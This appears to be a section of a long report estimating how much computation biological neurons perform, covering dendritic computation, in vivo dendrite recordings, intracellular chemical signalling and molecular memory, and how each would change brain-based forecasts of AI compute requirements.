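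## What a single neuron can compute, and whether living brains use it

The amount of computation needed to imitate a neuron does not show how much useful work the neuron does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to teach a neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Paul Christiano doubted that a neuron could do this, according to Open Philanthropy's notes from its discussions with him. A June 2026 preprint reported that a simulated layer 5 cell can learn to classify images and sounds.

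A forecaster also needs to know how much arithmetic those tasks take on an ordinary computer, and whether neurons do anything similar in living animals. The amount of arithmetic can be compared with one neuron's share of the baseline estimate, which is 10^4 FLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s divided among 10^11 neurons).

### Tasks that a point neuron cannot do

A point neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights works for some tasks, which are called linearly non-separable. The smallest example is exclusive-or, in which the cell should fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is active. The threshold cannot be below zero, or the cell would fire with no input. Each input alone has to exceed the threshold, so the two together also exceed it, and the cell wrongly fires when both are active.

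Parity extends exclusive-or to more inputs, so the cell should fire if an odd number of them are active. Changing any one input reverses the correct answer, so a single input carries no information about it. Ten inputs can form 1,024 patterns, and the best point neuron gets 638 of them (62%) right, for example by firing whenever at least five inputs are active.

### Training a neuron through its twin

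A program usually trains an artificial network by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error, then adjusting all the weights together. This is hard to do with a detailed neuron model, which is a large system of differential equations. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, introduces TwinProp, a method that avoids this difficulty.

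TwinProp uses a "digital twin" of the neuron, a deep network that predicts the neuron's output to the millisecond, much like the seven-layer network of 2020. A layer of adjustable wiring in front of the twin sets which inputs reach which points on the dendrites, and how strongly. For each training example, the program measures the error in the twin's output, traces it back through the twin and adjusts the wiring. The detailed neuron model can then use the resulting wiring. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) had already described a similar arrangement, in which each incoming axon makes several contacts at different places on the dendritic tree.

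After training, a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell could classify naturalistic images and sounds with "remarkably high accuracy", according to the preprint. It did significantly better than a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. It also learned exclusive-or, ten-bit parity and random Boolean functions, which assign an arbitrary yes or no to each pattern of inputs. Point neurons are limited to 62% on the parity task, so good synaptic weights alone could not explain the model's result. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors' contribution or other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or collapsed the dendritic tree. Harder tasks used nonlinearities across more of the tree.

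Christiano's doubt therefore looks wrong in the case of the simulated neuron. But the method of training matters a great deal. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* trained a detailed model of the same type of cell with only excitatory synapses and the much simpler rule that perceptrons use. The cell did about as well as an ordinary perceptron at sorting patterns into two groups, and at telling two patterns apart after noise had switched some of their inputs. The wide variety of active channels in its dendrites gave it little or no advantage with this training.

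### How much arithmetic the same tasks take

A computer can solve ten-bit parity by adding up the inputs and checking whether the total is odd, which takes about 10 FLOP. An ordinary network can do it with ten hidden units. The first unit switches on if at least one input is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output alternately adds and subtracts the units, for a total of 110 multiply-adds and ten cut-offs, or 230 FLOP. *Single Neuron for Solving XOR like Nonlinear Problems* tests a single artificial unit on parity problems with up to 25 inputs. A random Boolean function of ten inputs takes even less arithmetic, because a program can store the 1,024 answers and look up the right one.

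Classifying images and sounds takes more computation. A large pyramidal cell has about 10,000 synapses to adjust, so an ordinary network with 10,000 weights is a reasonable comparison. If the network uses each weight once, it takes 20,000 FLOP to classify one example. The table compares these amounts with the computation needed to imitate the cell, assuming that a neuron gives ten answers a second.

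| What the computer does | FLOP per answer | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-bit parity by addition | 10 | 100 |
| Ten-bit parity with ten hidden units | 230 | 2,300 |
| Images or sounds with a 10,000-weight network | 20,000 | 2×10^5 |
| Imitating the neuron with a leaky memory model, updated when spikes arrive | – | 4×10^6 |
| Imitating the neuron with the seven-layer network | – | 2×10^10 |

A point neuron cannot compute parity, yet the computation takes less than one neuron's share of the baseline, which is 10^4 FLOP/s. The seven-layer network would need nearly nine million times as much arithmetic as the ten hidden units to compute the same answer.

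The row for images and sounds is the least certain. A 10,000-weight network might do better or worse than the neuron on the same examples, and a convolutional network would use each weight many times. Beating a perceptron shows that the neuron can do more than one simple unit, but not how many units it would take to match it. Forecasters would learn most from comparing the neuron with ordinary networks of increasing size to find the smallest one that matches it.

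If each of the cortex's 1.2×10^10 pyramidal cells computes as much as a 10,000-weight network run ten times a second, together they perform 2.4×10^15 FLOP/s. Adding 10^15 for all the other neurons gives a multiplier of about 3. At a hundred runs a second, the multiplier is about 25.

Most of this increase comes from updating every synapse on a fixed schedule, rather than from the dendrites. A program that did arithmetic only when spikes arrived would bring the multipliers of 3 and 25 closer to 1. Dendrites let the neuron solve harder problems with the same number of synapses, but a perceptron with 10,000 inputs also takes 20,000 FLOP per answer, because it too uses each weight once.

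### Whether a brain could learn such tasks

TwinProp needs an accurate copy of the neuron to trace errors through, and nobody knows of anything in the brain that could serve as that copy. The result therefore shows that suitable synapse settings exist, but not that a brain could find them.

Researchers have proposed more realistic rules for a smaller problem called feature binding. A cell might have to fire for a green triangle or an orange square, but not for a green square or an orange triangle. A point neuron cannot do this because it only compares the sum of its inputs with a threshold. The two pairs that should make it fire contain the same four inputs as the two that should not, so their sums add up to the same total. If the first two sums are both above the threshold, the other two cannot both be below it.

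*A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* tests model neurons with active, passive or no dendrites on this task. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* solves it with a rule that uses the calcium near each synapse and a reward signal. Both learning rules are biologically plausible, but feature binding with four inputs is a much smaller task than recognising a photograph. *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic plateau potentials* notes that nobody knows whether single neurons solve feature binding in living brains, or whether any brain region needs to.

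Moving synapses may be as important as strengthening them. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained small artificial dendritic trees to distinguish classes that differ only in the correlations between inputs. The trees did this well only if they had nonlinear branches and could rewire their synapses.

If brains learn where to put synapses, training has to find those positions as well as the synapses' strengths. Choosing among 25 branches takes 4.6 bits, about the same as the minimum of 4.7 bits that one study estimated a synapse's strength holds. Learned positions could therefore double the information that a neuron has to learn. Running the neuron would take no extra arithmetic, since a synapse contributes one multiply-add wherever it sits. If data requirements grow as the 0.8 power of the number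 of parameters, as Cotra assumes, doubling the parameters multiplies training compute by 1.7 and delays a forecast by about three months at measured growth rates.

### Logic in brain slices

Experiments on real neurons have tested much simpler functions. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) discusses the first electrical recordings from inside the dendrites of human cortical neurons, made by two teams. Both teams found that the dendrites can produce spikes. In 2020 the team led by Albert Gidon reported an unusual calcium spike that is strongest when the input is just above the threshold and weakens as the input grows.

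A branch with such a spike can perform exclusive-or, because either of two groups of synapses triggers the spike alone, but both together provide too much input and suppress it. The recordings established the spike's unusual response to input, but the exclusive-or came from a computer model built on them, as *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic plateau potentials* notes. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that, in the work that produced this model, the cell body performs an ordinary "or". An exclusive-or in a branch affects behaviour only if it changes the cell body's output.

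*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* examines when the effect occurs. In simulated dendrites without calcium channels, activating more synapses raised the voltage until it levelled off. Adding the channels produced the kind of response that exclusive-or needs, in which the voltage does not rise steadily with the input. But a program can easily compute exclusive-or by adding the two inputs and checking whether the total is exactly one.

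A French team led by Romain Cazé obtained more direct evidence by making a real neuron do feature binding, and published the experiment in *Scientific Reports*. Adrien's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected*, a news item based on an account from the research agency CNRS, describes how the researchers used lasers to release glutamate at chosen points on the dendrites, with some points representing shapes and others colours. They used an electrode on the cell to confirm that it responded to the right combinations.

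The theory behind the experiment does not require dendritic spikes. Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) showed in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* that a branch whose response saturates is enough. Suppose that each active input contributes 1, that no branch can contribute more than 1.2, and that the cell fires at 1.5. Put "triangle" and "orange" on one branch, and "square" and "green" on another:

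- green triangle: 1 + 1 = 2, so the cell fires
- orange square: 1 + 1 = 2, so the cell fires
- orange triangle: both inputs share the first branch, which gives 1.2, so the cell stays silent
- green square: both inputs share the second branch, which gives 1.2, so the cell stays silent

The whole calculation takes about six arithmetic steps. The experiment is good evidence that a real neuron can perform computations that a point neuron cannot. But the researchers chose where and when to stimulate the cell, so the experiment provides no evidence about what inputs the cell would receive in a living brain.

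### Dendritic spikes in freely moving rats

In *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* (2017), Moore, Ravassard and colleagues recorded from what were probably dendrites for up to four days at a time. They implanted bundles of four fine electrodes in nine rats. In a few cases, the brain's support cells sealed a piece of dendrite against the electrode tips, which let the electrodes pick up its internal voltage without piercing it. The 194 bundles yielded 25 such recordings.

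During deep sleep, the dendrites produced an average of 7.1 spikes a second, compared with 1.6 for cell bodies the team recorded nearby. The dendrites spiked five times as often as pyramidal neurons in particular during sleep, and ten times as often while the rats explored. Their spikes also carried about as much information about the rats' movements as spikes from cell bodies did.

Moore and colleagues call the dendrites "putative" because they identified them from signal shape and other indirect evidence. They also compared the dendrites with the cell bodies of other neurons, so they could not tell which dendritic spikes affected the output of the cell that produced them.

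Even if the rates are right, the dendritic spikes themselves add little to an estimate of the brain's computation. Suppose a pyramidal cell has 25 independent branches, each of which spikes 16 times a second, ten times the rate of the cell bodies during sleep. Simulating these 400 dendritic spikes a second at 100 FLOP each takes 40,000 FLOP/s per cell, or about 5×10^14 FLOP/s for all the cortex's pyramidal cells, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. Working out when each branch will spike could take more computation, because the program may have to keep updating branches that end up not spiking.

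### Branches that part ways with the cell body

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that dendrites compute independently of the cell body, one under the headline *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*. They were describing *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (*Science*, 2026), by Asako Noguchi, Satoshi Terada and colleagues in Attila Losonczy's group. The researchers recorded voltage along the dendrites and at the cell bodies of neurons in CA3, part of the hippocampus, while mice explored virtual spaces. Many of these neurons are "place cells", which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

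When mice were in familiar spaces, their dendrites generally matched the cell body, according to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026). When the researchers moved the reward, the cell bodies adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern. When the mice entered a new space, some dendrites changed before the cell body adopted the new pattern. Mesa (2026) adds in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* that the dendrites far from the cell body learned a new space first.

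This is the strongest evidence so far that branches of a neuron do different things during behaviour, but the cause of these differences is less clear. The neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau told Mesa that CA3 neurons connect to one another so densely that a dendrite's apparent independence may partly come from the surrounding network. A branch could show a new pattern early because it receives input from other cells that have already learned the pattern.

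Losonczy said that dendrites "dramatically expand" a neuron's computational capacity, but the experiment did not measure capacity in a unit forecasters could use. The strengths of a branch's own synapses, which the baseline already counts, may be enough to explain how it keeps an old pattern while the rest of the cell changes. The results support the subunit model, which gave a multiplier of about 25 when a program updates every branch each millisecond.

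### Evidence that dendrites and cell body act together

A month later, Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) reported on the same type of cell in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*. They measured calcium, which rises when a dendrite or cell body is active, in 34 neurons of mice running through virtual corridors. Dendrites were generally active at the same time as the cell body, though the sizes of their responses matched less well farther from the cell body. Some events probably started in the dendrites. A fast type was often followed by a temporary rise in the cell's activity that was unrelated to the animal's location. Balind and colleagues also reviewed earlier work on living animals and concluded that local dendritic activity was fairly uncommon and played a modest role.

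The two CA3 studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Balind and colleagues mostly used corridors the mice had learned over about two weeks. Noguchi and colleagues also found that dendritic activity generally matched cell-body activity in familiar surroundings. Voltage recordings in the neighbouring area CA1 also showed that the link between dendrites and the cell body weakens with distance, although isolated dendritic spikes were common there.

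The cortex matters more for estimates of the brain's computation, because the largest estimates come from its pyramidal cells. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, recorded several branches of the same layer 2/3 cell at once in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Branches more than 300 micrometres apart had a voltage correlation of 0.50 in awake mice and 0.73 under anaesthesia. Noise in the recordings lowers these figures. The researchers estimated that even branches with identical voltages would have shown correlations of only about 0.85 in awake mice and 0.94 under anaesthesia.

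Wong-Campos and colleagues found that brief spikes confined to one branch occurred 3.25 times a minute in awake mice, compared with 77 a minute that travelled back from the cell body. They never saw a local spike set off a spike at the cell body. Moore and colleagues' rate in sleeping rats, 7.1 a second, is about 130 times the local-spike rate in the mice. The teams studied different species and behaviour, and probably different parts of the dendritic tree, so it is hard to know which figure is more typical. Wong-Campos and colleagues had the advantage of seeing the dendrites while recording the cell body.

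Branches that share a voltage may still be able to act separately. When the researchers shone light on a single branch, the response stayed mostly within it. They concluded that the branches' voltages usually match because the branches receive similar inputs. The mice were sitting quietly or anaesthetised, but a demanding task might send more varied inputs to different branches. A puff of air on the whiskers produced long plateaus that may have been NMDA spikes, but these spread widely over the dendritic tree.

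The dendrites did change how the cell's own spikes travelled outwards. The first spike in a burst reached the far branches at about half the size of later ones, and spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds into the burst were the largest. This could affect which synapses change during learning. A program could imitate the effect with one scaling factor per branch for each spike, which would take a few dozen FLOP about once a second.

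For layer 5 cells, the type used in the TwinProp study, *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* reports an even closer link between the far dendrites and the cell body. In these cells in the visual cortex, almost every calcium event in the far dendrites also appeared nearer the cell body, while at least 40% of events at the cell body faded on the way to the far dendrites. If the far branches often did separate work, some of their activity should have stayed local. However, at least some of the recordings took only about five images a second, which is too slow to follow a single NMDA spike in detail. Wong-Campos and colleagues also warn that calcium and voltage can behave differently, because calcium spreads about 100,000 times more slowly than voltage and small differences in voltage can cause large differences in calcium.

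### Simple models of neurons in living brains

Another approach is to ignore dendrites and test whether simple models can predict when neurons fire in a living brain. Work discussed in *Nature Physics* in May 2026 did this for several brain regions and species. For each neuron, the researchers measured how its activity depended on each of its inputs separately, and then built the model that fits these measurements while assuming nothing about combinations. The result is equivalent to a simple artificial neuron:

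P(fires) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ))

Here xᵢ is 1 if input i is active and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is that input's weight, and b sets how readily the neuron fires with no input. These models explained most of the variability in the neurons' activity. They also predicted complicated patterns that the researchers had not used to build them.

Dehghani's objection to judging neurons by such models also applies here, because the inputs in such an analysis are other recorded neurons, which may be only a small fraction of the thousands that connect to a real cell.

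The result is still hard to reconcile with neurons that regularly compute anything like parity. When all input patterns are equally likely, no single input is informative about parity, so a model built from the inputs' separate effects would explain nothing. In Dehghani's two-branch neuron, separate effects capture 55% of the available information. The recordings are therefore compatible with branches that detect combinations of inputs, which takes little arithmetic. They make it less likely that neurons spend much of their time computing the harder functions that TwinProp trained its simulated cell to perform.

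### The multiplier this evidence supports

The delays below assume the measured growth rates and no increase in the number of things to learn.

| Reading of the evidence | Multiplier | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons mostly add up their inputs | 1 | none |
| Dendrites spike as often as Moore and colleagues found | 1.5 | 2 months |
| Every cortical pyramidal cell does the work of a 10,000-weight network ten times a second | 3 | 6 months |
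| The same, a hundred times a second, or 25 branches updated every millisecond | 25 | 1.4 years |

A multiplier of about 3 is a reasonable central estimate. It assumes that every pyramidal cell in the cortex continuously does the kind of work that only a carefully trained simulation has done. This is generous, because dendrites and cell bodies often act together in living animals. The hippocampal recordings are a reason to keep 25 within the range. If neurons also learn where to place their synapses, the delay grows by about three months.

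The multiplier of 50 from the leaky memory model is still the better figure for someone who wants to replace neurons without knowing what they compute. It is higher because that model has to reproduce the cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond, whether or not the brain uses that detail.

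## Chemical signalling and memory inside the cell

The neuron models in the last three sections are electrical, and most of them keep the strength of every synapse fixed. In a living neuron, chemical reactions change those strengths, move channels in and out of the membrane, and switch genes on and off. These changes can affect the signals a cell sends, so a program that learns as a brain does has to reproduce some of them. Published estimates of the computation required range from 10^17 to 4×10^29 operations per second for the whole brain.

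Some researchers also think molecules inside the cell, rather than synapses, store memories. If they are right, a brain could store far more than its number of synapses suggests, though it would not necessarily compute more.

### From calcium to genes

The best-studied pathway strengthens a synapse after heavy use. It begins at the NMDA receptor, which lets calcium into the cell when it opens. Anders Sandberg, in a passage that Open Philanthropy reproduces, cites a figure of 250 calcium ions on the receiving side of a synapse, few enough for chance to matter.

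The calcium binds to a small protein, calmodulin, which activates an enzyme, CaMKII. Each CaMKII complex has 12 similar units. An active unit attaches phosphate groups to other proteins and can attach one to the unit beside it, which then stays active after the calcium has gone. This activity brings more AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast current, to the synapse. The next spike therefore has a larger effect. Strong or repeated signals also reach the cell's nucleus and switch on genes, and the resulting proteins help the change last. The times below are approximate.

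| Step | Begins after the input | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium enters through NMDA receptors | milliseconds | tens of milliseconds |
| Calmodulin activates CaMKII | under a second | a minute or two |
| More AMPA receptors reach the synapse | about a minute | an hour or more |
| Genes switch on | minutes | hours |
| New proteins stabilise the synapse | about an hour | days, perhaps years |

Memories can last for decades, but most proteins last only days. In 1985 John Lisman proposed that a group of enzyme units can stay on while the cell replaces its members one at a time, as long as active units switch on their neighbours faster than other enzymes switch them off. Paul Miller and colleagues simulated such a switch in 2005 and found that about 15 complexes of the enzyme CaMKII could hold their state for between a few years and a human lifetime, even though the cell replaces each complex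 about every 30 hours.

Measurements in brain slices have not supported the idea that CaMKII stores memories permanently, because its activity at a synapse fades within a minute or two. Other molecules may store them. Panayiotis Tsokas and colleagues reported in 2024 that two proteins, KIBRA and PKMzeta, bind together at strengthened synapses, and that drugs blocking this binding disrupt month-old memories in mice.

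Lisman's switch is still a useful example of how a lot of chemistry can do very little computation. Fifteen complexes contain 180 units, all reacting continually, and together they store one bit. A program could replace them with that bit and a rule for when to flip it.

The compute needed for the faster steps depends mostly on how often a program updates them. Updating the calcium at every synapse each millisecond, at 5 FLOP per update, would take 5×10^17 to 5×10^18 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. But calcium rises only after a spike arrives. If the program updates it only for the 50 milliseconds after each synaptic event, each event takes 250 FLOP, and 10^14 events a second take 2.5×10^16 FLOP/s. If a formula for the rise and decay can replace the step-by-step updates and takes perhaps 10 FLOP per event, the total falls to 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as the baseline's central value.

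### What the large estimates count

Upinder Bhalla, who builds computer models of this chemistry, describes "an enormous and largely hidden layer of molecular computation" in *Molecular computation in neurons* (2014). He says the usual electrical account leaves this layer out, and that its main task is to recognise which patterns of input should leave a lasting trace. Carlsmith reports Bhalla's figure as 10^6 computations per second per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, that is 100 to 1,000 computations per synapse per second.

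In a model that Bhalla published in 2017, inputs arriving one after another along a short stretch of dendrite set off a chemical wave, which grows only if they arrive in the right order and at the right speed. A stretch of 5 to 30 micrometres could recognise sequences with 0.2 to 5 seconds between inputs, much longer than most electrical effects last.

To simulate a wave like this, a program can divide the neuron into about 10,000 boxes, each a micrometre across, and track two chemicals in each. The time step has to be short enough that molecules do not skip over a box:

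time step ≤ (box width)² / (2 × *D*)

*D* measures how fast the chemical diffuses. At 10 square micrometres per second, which is typical of a protein, the limit is 0.05 seconds, or 20 updates a second. At 10 FLOP per update, the neuron needs 4×10^6 FLOP/s, close to Bhalla's figure. Recognising the sequence takes much less computation. A program could record when each recent input arrived and check the order, using perhaps 5 FLOP per input. A neuron with 10,000 synapses and one spike a second at each would need 50,000 FLOP/s.

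In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), the philosopher Paul Thagard estimates the brain's computation by counting proteins. A typical cell has about a billion, many of which act as switches. He multiplies a billion by 100 billion neurons and gets 10^17, although the product is 10^20. He then supposes that hormones let one neuron influence a million others, treats every protein as a small processor, and arrives at 10^23 calculations per second. Correcting the multiplication would raise this to 10^26. Sandberg and Bostrom's report for the Future of Humanity Institute also gives Thagard's estimate as 10^23, but Carlsmith lists it as 10^21.

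The calculation leaves out how often each connection performs a calculation. Multiplying proteins by connections gives a number of connections, which equals the number of calculations per second only if each connection performs exactly one per second. The hormonal factor is also too large, because a hormone that reaches a million neurons mixes into a single concentration, which a program can store as one number for all of them.

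A count of proteins also doesn't distinguish brains from other organs. Thagard describes liver cells as computers too, because they take in chemical signals, process them with proteins and release glucose in response. By his method, a liver with as many cells as the brain has neurons would have as many processors. But he says livers have no mental properties, so a brain's abilities cannot come from the number of proteins.

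His broader argument does not depend on the figure. Dopamine, stress hormones and caffeine change how people solve problems and make decisions, so a purely electrical model leaves out something that affects thought. But a chemical can have a large effect on thought while adding little arithmetic to a model. For example, raising the dopamine level might change one number that adjusts the responses of a million neurons.

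The highest of the three estimates comes from Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, an effort to simulate brain tissue in detail. In a 2018 video, he estimated that simulating the human brain in real time at the molecular level would take about 4×10^29 FLOP/s. A 2012 article quoted him as estimating 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation, so his two figures differ by a factor of about 4×10^11.

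The size of the boxes can account for most of the gap between Bhalla's and Markram's estimates. If the boxes in the chemical-wave simulation are 10 nanometres across instead of a micrometre, each old box becomes a million new ones, and the shorter distance requires 10,000 times as many time steps. If the program also tracks 100 chemicals instead of two, it needs 2×10^18 FLOP/s for each neuron and 2×10^29 for the brain. Markram may have reached his figure differently, but simulating chemistry at that scale will take about this much computation.

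| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second | Multiplier | Delay at measured growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla | a million chemical computations per second in each neuron | 10^17 | 100 | 2 years |
| Thagard, as published | proteins and hormonal connections | 10^23 | 10^8 | 8 years |
| Thagard, corrected | the same | 10^26 | 10^11 | 11 years |
| Markram | molecular processes in fine detail | 4×10^29 | 4×10^14 | 14 years |

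These delays are much too short in every row except the first, because growth in computing would slow long before computing power increased by so many factors of ten.

Only Bhalla tries to count chemical computations. Thagard counts parts, and Markram's figure is the compute needed to run a simulation. Even Bhalla's 10^17 may be higher than the compute needed for the task, as the chemical wave example suggests, and nobody has shown that one of his computations equals one FLOP.

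### Slow, diffuse and infrequent

Carlsmith expects most of this chemistry to add little to the brain estimate, partly because it is slow. Many chemical signals act through receptors that start a chain of reactions instead of opening a channel directly, and their effects take from hundreds of milliseconds to minutes. Signals that diffuse between cells can take even longer.

These chemical signals are also less precise in space. Neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers such as oxytocin, can drift hundreds of micrometres and act on whole populations of neurons. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that such global signals may matter a great deal to how a model works but will not add much to its computation.

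Neuropeptide releases are also rare. A nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet, and one estimate is that each oxytocin cell releases a packet every few seconds. If every neuron in the brain released one every three seconds, there would be 3×10^10 releases a second, at least 300 times fewer than the number of synaptic events.

Physical rewiring is rarer still. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. If 5% of a human brain's 10^15 synapses changed in that time, about 40 million would change each second. Using a million FLOP for each change would take only 4×10^13 FLOP/s, or 4% of the baseline's central value.

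Carlsmith does not think the argument from speed is conclusive. Adam Marblestone told him that slow processes might be so numerous that together they require a lot of computation. For example, suppose a program tracks the activity of 20,000 genes in each of 10^11 neurons and updates each gene once a minute. That is 3×10^13 updates a second, which is within the baseline's range for synaptic events. At 100 FLOP per update, this takes 3×10^15 FLOP/s and gives a multiplier of about 4. Marblestone is therefore right that slow processes don't necessarily add little computation, but even this very thorough model of the genes stays within the baseline's range.

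Eve Marder, who studies the small circuit of neurons that controls a crab's stomach, objects to separating fast processes in neurons from slow ones. She says the separation comes partly from the limits of experiments and computer models, and that the two kinds of process interact in real neurons. She also thinks neurons have many overlapping types of ion channel so that they can move smoothly between modes of operation. According to her interview with Open Philanthropy, a model with three types of channel would change its behaviour abruptly where a real neuron with eight changes gradually.

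Her argument makes it riskier to leave out a slow process, but it does not mean that including one takes much computation. Going from three types of channel to eight increases the arithmetic less than threefold. Interaction is a bigger problem if a slow reaction depends on the exact timing of fast ones. Bhalla notes that some forms of learning depend on the order of two spikes only a few milliseconds apart, so a program would have to check the timing at each spike, even though the resulting change in the synapse may take minutes.

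Eric Jonas, who applied neuroscience methods to the 6502 chip, has not heard a convincing argument for a limit on how much state a neuron can store. A neuron's state is everything about its present condition that affects what it does later. If the cell stored information in thousands of chemical variables, a model with one number per synapse would miss it. Seth Grant, who studies the proteins of the synapse, also expects a lot of hidden complexity. He writes in *Molecular Computers in the Brain* that the computational complexity of a single synapse "far outweighs" that of most circuit models.

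Evolution might explain some of this complexity. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, told Open Philanthropy that living things need parts with overlapping functions, because otherwise a single mutation could disable the whole system. On this account, much of a neuron's chemistry is a backup that a computer does not need to copy. But De Schutter doubts that modellers know which parts they can safely leave out.

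### A synapse with many variables

In one theory, the extra chemical variables help a network learn quickly without quickly losing older memories. A network that keeps learning has to change its synapses, and each change can overwrite older memories. If synapses change easily, the network forgets quickly, but if they barely change, it learns slowly. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed this theory in *Computational principles of synaptic memory consolidation* (2016).

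Their synapse works like a row of beakers with tubes between them. The level in the first beaker is the synaptic weight. An experience adds or removes liquid there, and the change then spreads slowly into beakers further along, each larger than the last and with a narrower tube. Later experiences disturb the first beaker, but the others pull its level back towards where it was. For beaker *k*, the level *u* changes as:

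Cₖ × duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁ × (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ × (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

Cₖ is the size of beaker k and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next one. If each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, the level in each beaker changes four times more slowly than in the previous one. Fifteen beakers then cover timescales from one second to more than eight years.

In earlier models, the number of memories a network could hold grew with the square root of the number of synapses, so a network with 100 times as many synapses could hold ten times as many memories. With the chain of beakers, it could hold nearly 100 times as many. The variables could correspond to steps like those in the table above, from brief enzyme activity to lasting changes in structure, but the model does not link them to particular molecules.

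Carlsmith estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that a synapse with multiple variables takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single variable. For the high end, he assumes that the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of variables. He bases the low end on a 2018 experiment in which Christos Kaplanis and colleagues gave an artificial learning system 30 extra variables per synapse. The system forgot less when it switched between tasks, and the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

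In principle the extra arithmetic could be even smaller, because a variable that changes four times more slowly needs only a quarter as many updates. If each variable in a long chain changes four times more slowly than the one before it, the total arithmetic is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... times that of the first variable, which never exceeds 4/3, but storage grows with every variable added.

At 30 FLOP per synaptic event and 10^14 events a second, the full chain would take 3×10^15 FLOP/s. Adding this to the central estimate would multiply it by 4 and push the forecast date back by about seven months. With the saving from slow updates, the multiplier would be barely above 1. Carlsmith's high-end allowance of 100 FLOP per event covers the chain with or without that saving.

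Carlsmith sees two ways learning could take much more computation. A program might have to update the learning variables at every synapse each millisecond, instead of only after a spike. Konrad Kording suggests that the brain might also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. There is no direct evidence for either possibility, but learning is one of the least certain parts of Carlsmith's estimate.

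### The case for memories in molecules

In the theories described so far, molecules maintain a synapse's strength. The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks memories are stored somewhere other than in synapses. He and Adam Philip King made this argument in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009).

He points out that animals remember quantities and use them later in ways they could not have foreseen. Western scrub jays that have hidden both worms and peanuts look for the worms first after four hours, but prefer the peanuts after five days, when the worms have gone bad. The bird has to remember what it hid, where and how long ago, and combine these facts when it gets hungry.

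Gallistel doubts that synaptic weights can hold such facts. Suppose a synapse strengthens each time two events occur close together. Ten pairings 300 milliseconds apart might produce the same weight as 20 pairings 500 milliseconds apart, so nothing could recover the interval from the weight. But a molecule such as RNA can hold a number as a sequence of chemical letters, much as a computer holds one as a sequence of bits. Cells already have machinery for copying and reading such sequences.

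This argument applies to a single synapse, but a group of synapses can store an interval. If different input cells become active at different times after a signal, learning can strengthen the synapses from those active at 300 milliseconds. Theories of the cerebellum have long explained the timing of learned movements this way.

*Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Fredrik Johansson and colleagues, 2014) tested whether Purkinje cells rely on patterns of incoming activity to time a learned response. An animal that repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air to the eye learns to blink at the right moment, and its Purkinje cells learn to pause their firing at about that time. The researchers replaced the tone with electrical stimulation of the fibres that lead directly to the Purkinje cell in ferrets, so that activity earlier in the circuit could not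 supply the timing. They also blocked the nearby inhibitory cells with a drug. The Purkinje cells still learned to time their pauses to the training interval, which was a few hundred milliseconds.

This is the best evidence that a single neuron can store a quantity outside the pattern of its synaptic weights. Most of the direct evidence comes from one group at Lund University, and nobody has identified the molecule that holds the interval. Imitating the ability would take very little computation. A timer using 10 FLOP every millisecond in each of the brain's 15 million Purkinje cells would use 1.5×10^11 FLOP/s in total, a tiny fraction of the baseline.

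Even cells with no synapses show a simple kind of memory. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues gave human kidney cells chemical pulses that imitate the signals a neuron receives during learning. Four short pulses with gaps between them switched on a memory-related gene more strongly, and for longer, than one continuous pulse of the same total length, much as people remember better when they space out their study. The result shows that ordinary cell chemistry responds to the timing of past signals, although a count of recent pulses is much simpler than a memory of where food is.

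### Moving memories with RNA

A 2018 experiment seemed to transfer a memory from one animal to another. David Glanzman's group gave electric shocks to the tails of sea slugs, which made them pull in their siphons for longer when touched. The researchers then took RNA from the slugs' nervous systems and injected it into unshocked slugs. A day later, the recipients kept their siphons in for about 40 seconds when touched, far longer than slugs injected with RNA from unshocked animals. Blocking a chemical modification of the recipients' DNA prevented the effect.

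The memory involved is one of the simplest kinds. The shocks made the slugs react more strongly in general but did not teach them about a particular place or object. RNA that makes sensory neurons more excitable would produce the same result without carrying any record of what happened. When the group added the RNA to sensory neurons in a dish, the neurons became more excitable.

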